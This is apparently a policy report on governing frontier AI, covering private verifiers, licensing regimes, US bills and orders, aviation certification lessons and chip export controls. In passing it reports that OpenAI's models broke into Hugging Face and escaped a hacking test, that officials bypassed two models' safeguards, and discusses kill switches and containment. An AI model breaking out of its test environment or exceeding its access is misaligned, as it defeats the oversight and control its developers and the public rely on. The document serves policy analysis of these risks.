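### Would competing verifiers be better or just kinder?

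In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that a government should set the outcome regulation must achieve and let licensed private regulators choose the methods. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The government would monitor the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short. This differs from self-regulation because elected officials, not the industry, set the goal.

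The argument for private regulators is that they could pay AI engineers market salaries, which governments struggle to do, and could replace a useless test within a month. If one firm invented a cheaper way to detect a dangerous capability, developers would want to hire that firm, and its rivals would have to catch up. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the federal bill on similar grounds, since it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also argues that private bodies can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

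Verification firms compete to please whoever picks them. Developers may want a fast and clever verifier, but they also want one that passes them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

The deterrence sum from the first section applies to verifiers too. To use invented figures, suppose a client pays a verifier $5 million a year and has a 40% chance of leaving after a critical report. Honesty then costs the verifier an expected $2 million. If the government would catch a false pass 5% of the time and revoke a licence worth $20 million, lying costs an expected $1 million, so a verifier that cared only about money would lie. If the chance of being caught rose to 20%, lying would cost an expected $4 million, and the same verifier would be honest.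 This is why the government needs to re-check verifiers' work often when they compete for clients. It could re-check less often if developers couldn't choose their verifiers.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, answers that the FRONTIER Act lets the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves unreliable in practice. That would work well for common harms, because officials would soon notice if one verifier's clients suffered twice as many data leaks as another's. But catastrophes are too rare to expose a careless verifier this way. It might approve ten dangerous models without any visible harm, and officials might discover its carelessness only after the kind of disaster the system was meant to prevent.

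Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that their approach will not work in all circumstances. It seems best suited to model testing and compliance, where a government can state the outcome clearly and check it, and least suited to deciding how much catastrophic risk is tolerable. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would buy these services, though the proposal predates Anthropic.

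### What the state still has to do

Deciding who is fit to audit takes technical skill inside the government. Under the July bill, a would-be verifier must submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology, and the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry. Audits could also be delayed, because very large developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses one that can take on a client. If no applicant qualifies, the duty never starts. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they remain.

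Re-checking takes fewer people than auditing, but they have to be just as skilled. If six very large developers each received two assessments a year and the government repeated one in five, it would repeat two or three a year. With five engineers working two months on each, that comes to about two full-time jobs. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to validate an old one, but it doesn't set a minimum number, so an underfunded office could order none.

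A re-check also needs evidence that existed before anyone asked for it. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late unless companies record their decisions as they make them. An engineer explaining in December why the company released a model in March will tend to remember the good reasons. The July bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but this does little to help auditors check a decision that nobody recorded.

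The accounting profession learned much of this through scandal. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which paid it even more for other services than for the audits. Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to register the auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and discipline them, but private firms continued to do the audits.

AI verifiers would face lighter discipline. The July bill forbids them to make knowing misrepresentations, but its verification chapter sets no fine for doing so, and only the general federal law against lying to the government might apply. The bill also protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, since no small firm could insure itself against a $1 billion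 disaster and none would enter the market unprotected. But immunity this broad removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful.

That leaves the loss of the licence, which is hard to use when there are only three or four verifiers. Closing one would leave several developers with nobody to assess them, so officials would be tempted to overlook a serious fault. Smaller penalties would be more believable. The bill already requires a named person to sign each assessment, so the state could fine that person or bar them from the work for some years, and let the firm carry on.

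## What would a licensing system require of the state?

Under a licensing system, releasing a model would be illegal until an authority approved it. A developer that fails an audit, by contrast, can release its model anyway unless some other law stops it. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its plan is safe enough, whereas officials who want to fine a company must show that it did something wrong.

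Licensing is the strongest domestic option, but in a weak state it can easily be worse than no licensing, because customers and investors will assume that someone competent has reviewed any model with an official licence.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that is unusually good at biology. It applies to the agency for a license, describing the model, its intended users and how they will access it. It attaches a safety case, in which it might argue that filters block requests for help with pathogens and that thieves could not easily copy the weights. The agency needs a published standard for how much evidence is enough, so that the decision does not depend on which official reviews the application.

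Government staff, or a private verifier acting for them, then test the model by repeating the developer's most important experiments and trying to get past its filters. They need the model with its filters off, secure computers to run it on, and a few people who can recognize a dangerous answer.

The licensing agency has to decide on each application by a deadline and give reasons. The law should specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the application is then approved automatically, a company gains by overwhelming the agency with paperwork. If it is refused automatically, an understaffed agency can block a release without making a decision.

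The agency may attach conditions to its approval, such as selling only to verified laboratories for the first three months, and it must check that the developer follows them. Developers also keep changing their models after release, by retraining them or connecting them to new tools. The licence therefore needs a rule about which changes require a new application, and the agency will probably spend much of its time arguing about that rule.

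The agency can suspend or withdraw a licence, which works while the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and withdrawal achieves very little. The agency should therefore demand stronger evidence before it lets anyone publish weights than before it lets a company sell access.

### Training, internal deployment and release

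A state can require permission at any of three stages, and the choice determines what it can prevent.

| Licence | What the state can stop | What officials can examine | What the licence misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | The creation of a model | Plans, security, computing power and the company's record | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| To deploy internally | Use by the company's staff and AI agents | The trained model | Accidents during training and testing |
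| To release | Sales to customers and publication of weights | The model and evidence from internal use | Theft, escape and misuse before release |

The rule most likely to have helped prevent OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is a condition on how developers contain a model while testing its hacking ability, and a training licence is the natural place for it. A release licence would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. A licence for internal deployment might not have prevented it either, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which a licensing agency would have told it to do.

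Officials issue a training licence before the model exists, so they can't sensibly promise that it will be safe. They can check that the laboratory is secure and set points during training at which the developer must stop and run tests. This is a modest use of the licence, but it limits officials to judging things they can inspect.

### Does the United States already license models?

No American statute requires approval for a frontier model. For some time the government relied on agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

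President Trump expanded the practice on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

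The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that a threat of criminal charges accompanied it.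 *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but complied.

Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic suspended all access, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of its customers held foreign passports. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported that a second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted its limits on both models on 30 June after a review.

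Some observers conclude that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, though not in name. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls Executive Order 14409 "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial system it creates for reviewing models before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

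Companies do face pressure to accept voluntary tests. The order's disclaimer applies to only one section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department can use export law again. A developer that has watched a rival lose its two best models three days after launch has good reason to agree to a test.

Companies still have no duty to apply for a license, and one willing to risk an export order could release a model without doing so. The administration finished its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details remain confidential, so developers can't look up the standard their models have to meet. The legal basis is also uncertain. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic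 “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discusses the "unprecedented" controls on Anthropic. Export law is poorly suited to the task in any case, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when Americans have it.

The government has shown that it can veto a release, but it has few of the procedures that would make the veto predictable. This judgement rests largely on one episode, and nobody outside the process knows how often a developer has delayed or changed a model because of the testers' findings.

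### The December bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and wanted to make them compulsory for every developer.

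The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

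The two bills could therefore work quite differently if the agency fell behind. Under MONITOR, an unreviewed model would have to wait. SAFE lets the Secretary block a model, so an unreviewed one might go ahead unless the final text requires the evaluators' approval first. If there were too few evaluators, that wording would decide whether companies faced delays or the public faced the risks of unreviewed models.

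SAFE also goes beyond individual models. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that these powers would in effect let CAISSI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people directing the work.

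A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce. Suppose a company were barred from more than doubling its models' score on a set of research tasks within six months. A new training method could take it past the limit by accident, and the company would find out only after the model existed. A limit on inputs is easier to check. If a company could devote no more than a fifth of its chips to research that AI agents run by themselves, an auditor could look for breaches in computing records of the kind Dean and Larsen propose. But the same chips achieve more each year, so the limit would have to tighten to have the same effect.

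Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could by then reach a given capability with about a fifteenth of the original computation.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws, and neither would Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which also lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators had been discussing a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let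 Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

A weak federal law could even reduce the government's power. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the draft Anthropic circulated in October would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. At the other extreme, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would require independent testing before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems outright. Under a ban, officials would not have to weigh benefits against risks, but they would still have to determine whether a given system is banned.

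### Stopping a model that is already running

Any licensing agency will sometimes approve a model that turns out to be dangerous, so it needs a way to stop such a model quickly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies.

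This would give federal officials the shutdown power that the three state laws lack. SAFE's emergency orders would also give them that power, and would be available almost immediately, unlike most of the bill's provisions.

The staffing needs are small but unusual. Someone must be on duty at all hours who can tell a real emergency from a false alarm and has the authority to act. Officials also need to rehearse with each company, since an untested shutdown switch may not work. The ability to throttle a model matters because a complete shutdown could cut off hospitals and banks, and an official will hesitate to order one on thin evidence. Slowing the model for an hour while engineers investigate is much easier to justify. None of these measures help once a copy of the model is running on computers the company doesn't control.

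### The case for licensing, and the objections

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is the best-known argument for licensing frontier AI. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models can spread quickly. If so, a state that waits for harm before acting may be unable to undo the damage. They proposed licences as one way to make developers comply with safety standards. They did not want to license every chatbot, and they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

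Three years later, the case for licensing looks stronger. In the summer of 2026, officials reportedly bypassed the safeguards on two newly released models, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test. The objections have also become more concrete.

Delay is the most expensive part of licensing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, waiting 30 days for a licence would cost the company roughly $550 million in revenue. ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* notes that even voluntary testing could hurt profits if it slows the rollout of new models. Delay can also hurt the public, since defenders may want a new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

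These sums also support a well-staffed agency. Hiring 20 more engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. If they cut every review by a week, each review of an Anthropic model would cost the company almost $130 million less, on the same assumption. Giving trusted partners early access reduces the harm to the public from a delay, because hospitals and power companies can start fixing their systems during the review. The best Chinese models are three to eight months behind, so a 30-day review would not by itself give up the American lead, but a nine-month review might.

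Licences can also protect the companies that already have them from competition. A large developer can spread the cost of an application over billions of dollars in sales, but a new rival can't, and incumbents may help to write the standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, which adds to this concern. Congress can reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and licensing only models near the frontier, whose developers are already rich. Some of the problem would remain, because a cheap model with a dangerous ability needs a review as much as an expensive one does.

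The most serious objection is political misuse, because whoever grants licences can favour friends and punish critics. In June one company suspended its best products because of a Commerce Department export directive whose grounds it disputed. Separately, the trusted-partner arrangements in Executive Order 14409 give officials a say in which businesses get a new model first. The testers may not be well insulated from politics either, since CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that federal agencies face a lawsuit over the secrecy of the testing framework, which the watchdog group Protect Democracy has criticised.

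This objection applies at least as strongly to the present practice as to a licensing law. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court, none of which Executive Order 14409 provides. Congress could also give the decision to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, though fixed terms protect commissioners less than they used to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five commissioners with staggered terms and no more than three from one party, but Trump dismissed one in June 2025.

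Another criticism is that licensing comes too late, because a company may use a model internally for months before applying to release it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. SAFE would provide this, but MONITOR requires approval only before release. Internal deployment is hard to define. If an engineer asks a half-trained model to fix a bug, the company could call that a test. A workable rule might allow a list of specified tests in a sealed environment and treat everything else as deployment. Evaluators would need access to the company's logs to check that it kept to the list.

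### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The American system for licensing aircraft failed even though it was old, respected and well funded. The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before anyone can fly passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification on its behalf. At Boeing about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen supervised them.

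The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so.

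The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents had reported undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on safety questions after Boeing objected.

Congress changed the system that December. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and a supervisor who interferes with a certifier can face a fine. The FAA may not delegate decisions about certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency also took back the final sign-off on each new MAX and returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. The reforms did not prevent an accident in January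 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts.

Boeing changed one number in MCAS, the 737 MAX flight-control software, which the FAA thought it understood. An AI licensing agency would face this problem constantly, because AI developers change whole models every few weeks. The 2020 reforms to aircraft certification suggest that a state can delegate routine checks but should have its own staff check the newest and most dangerous features. A company should also have to report any change that makes its safety case out of date, even if the change looks small.

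SAFE's evaluators would be government employees, which would give them an advantage over Boeing's certifiers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes dedicated examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of big banks and nuclear plants. It also proposes that agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards, with safeguards for each level, within six months. Examiners who spend years inside a company can come to share its views, so the NRC limits how long its resident inspectors may stay at one plant. The larger problem is that aviation's safety rules took decades of accidents to write, while AI evaluators would start with a hazard scale written within six months and very little experience of which tests predict harm.

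### Staff and fees

The NRC gives some idea of what mature licensing costs. In 2025 it had about 2,800 staff and a budget of a little over $940 million, and it oversaw 94 power reactors as well as thousands of medical and industrial users of radioactive material. Companies fund most of the budget through annual fees and, when they apply for a license, a charge of more than $300 for each hour staff spend on a standard review.

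An agency licensing frontier AI could be much smaller because it would have far fewer companies to license. Suppose there are eight developers, and each applies every year for two licences to train, two to deploy internally and two to release. If a training application takes four people four weeks and each of the others takes eight people six weeks, the reviews need about 1,800 person-weeks, or 40 technical staff. Three resident examiners at each company would bring the total to 64. With lawyers, security staff and managers, the agency might employ 120 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $48 million a year, or $6 million per developer.

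These figures are guesses, and the number of applications could easily triple if every significant update needed a licence. Even then, the cost would be small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Taking money from companies could make the regulator dependent on them, so Congress should set the fees itself and charge the same for a refusal as for an approval.

An AI agency would find it harder to hire evaluators than to fund them. Congress has let the main bank regulators set salaries above the normal federal scale, and the agency would need at least that freedom. It would also have to train new evaluators and get them security clearances before they saw an unreleased model. Some of SAFE's 18-month wait may therefore be unavoidable, but Congress could shorten it by funding the evaluators now, before it agrees on the rest of the law.

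## Can governments enforce AI rules through chips and data centres?

A developer that trains a model in secret won't apply for a licence, so officials have to find it themselves. Hardware is the easiest thing to look for, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one large data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this hardware is well suited to enforcement: it is hard to hide, sellers can withhold it, officials can count it, and very few companies can make it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy them.

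Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Outsiders can already estimate some chip shipments. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026.

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer needs about 29,000 chips to reach the American compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. With cooling, those chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for a power company to notice the new customer.

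### Four tools

Export controls determine who may buy the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. They can keep a foreign developer from assembling a large cluster, but they don't stop an American company with plenty of chips from skipping its safety tests.

US export controls on AI chips are in force, though with exceptions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on the machines that make them. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave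 the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text and none of the three bills was law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company. Identity checks on cloud customers, like those banks make, would let the government see who is renting and help stop a barred company from using a false name. The Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign customers in January 2024, but no general requirement appears to have followed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that Chinese customers may generally use chips in data centres outside China, subject to sanctions lists and limits on end use. A Chinese company that can't import a Blackwell chip may therefore be able to rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The AI Overwatch Act also targets this kind of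 remote access.

A third tool is a duty to report large training runs, which would tell officials that a powerful model may be coming while they still have time to ask about it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the Act's computing threshold, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring reports from cloud providers as well as developers, which would let officials compare the two.

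Location checks would show whether a chip is still in the country that was supposed to receive it. Jacob Feldgoise's team at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed five kinds of check and found that only physical inspections and "ping" checks met all its criteria (interview in Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 100 × *t* kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only make the reply slower.

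A smuggler can still evade a location check by disconnecting the chip, or by extracting its key and having another machine in Singapore respond in its place. A missing response may indicate smuggling, but chips also stop responding when they break.

No American law requires location checks yet. In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose ping checks or only "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can move the evidence.

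On 30 November, without waiting for a legal requirement, Nvidia said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This is useful, but Nvidia would be checking its own customers.

### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) The median would be about a third of China's total.

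The estimate combines two methods. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or overstated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gives a median of about 700,000.

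The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, and chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reached a similar estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. But Epoch AI modelled its second method on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were fully independent.

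Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips, less than a twentieth of the median estimate of the number smuggled. The controls therefore might not stop a Chinese developer from training a frontier model on smuggled chips, but they do make it more expensive. In two of the cases Epoch AI lists, the chips resold for about 30% and 100% more than the manufacturer's price. Smugglers also sell to many buyers, and chips spread across dozens of companies are of little use for a single large run.

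### Who checks?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US export controls on AI chips. As of 2025, it had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. These officers also check on machine tools, aircraft parts and other restricted exports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls cracking down on chip smuggling with these resources "almost impossible".

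A few more people would be enough to improve on this. Suppose, as a guess, that 60 data centres in Southeast Asia hold restricted chips, and that each needs two week-long surprise visits a year from two officers. That comes to 240 weeks of work a year, or five or six full-time officers. Even three times as many officers would cost very little compared with the value of the chips.

Prosecutors have had some success anyway. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that follow much the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork. In the largest known case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The indictment states that $510 million of servers reached China and suggests that the real amount was higher. BIS has other sources of information,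 including intelligence, industry tips and licensing records. In 2025 Reuters reported that officials were hiding tracking devices in some risky shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000. Megaspeed is suspected of sending some of the other 50,000 to China. No court has found that it did, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that it diverted none.

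The American government has confirmed only that it is investigating Megaspeed. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

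The case became a scandal that month, after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving chips to China. On 3 December Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had got Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

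Two years after the inquiry began, the public still doesn't know where the 50,000 chips are. Ping checks could have shown officials within days which chips were in Malaysia and which had stopped responding. But the checks would not have shown who was using the chips in Malaysia, and renting them to Chinese customers would generally have been legal.

### What a chip count leaves out

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who controls it or what it is used for. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

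Even an official who knows the customer's name may not know what the chips are doing. The same 10,000 chips could be training a language model, generating videos or answering users' questions. Electricity use and network traffic give some hints. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to monitor the type of work without exposing the customer's data, but warn that some ideas in this field still need fundamental research.

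Hardware records are as poor a guide to danger as compute thresholds, because a small training run can produce a specialised model that helps design pathogens. A trained model's weights also fit on a few disks, and someone who steals them needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. Chip controls designed to detect large clusters will not detect the smaller number the thief uses.

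Better algorithms make chip controls harder to enforce every year because the same job needs fewer chips. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the job that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 4,800 in a year and 800 in two. Those 800 would draw little more than a megawatt, and one Chinese dealer has described a single order of 2,000. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a particular ability and give a government time to prepare, but they can't contain it for long. They work best on the newest models, which still need the biggest clusters.

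Developers may also stop putting all their chips in one place. They have usually kept them together because the chips must constantly exchange results during training, which is slow over long distances. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. A developer could then spread 29,000 chips over 30 sites with fewer than 1,000 each, and a rule that applies to large data centres would cover none of them. A central register of who owns or rents the chips would be harder to evade, but only if officials could trace shell companies to their real owners, so identity checks would become more important as training spreads out.

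### Privacy, cost and trade

Location checks are less intrusive than they sound, because a ping reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about its work. For that reason, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the check does not enable government surveillance. Identity checks are more intrusive, because a list of who rents how many chips would reveal companies' plans and could leak. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any such scheme. A rule that covered only customers renting at least 1,000 chips at once would exempt nearly everyone.

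The industry's main public objection is feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different message in private. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers makes the account easier to believe.

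Cost is probably not the obstacle either. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, concludes that software alone could provide ping checks fairly cheaply. CSET's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks did. That is a good reason to prefer ping checks, though it doesn't show how much smuggling the checks would deter.

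The trade objections are harder to answer. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that send data to an American server. Supporters reply that better tracking would let the Commerce Department approve more exports, because it would have less reason to refuse a whole country for fear of a few smugglers.

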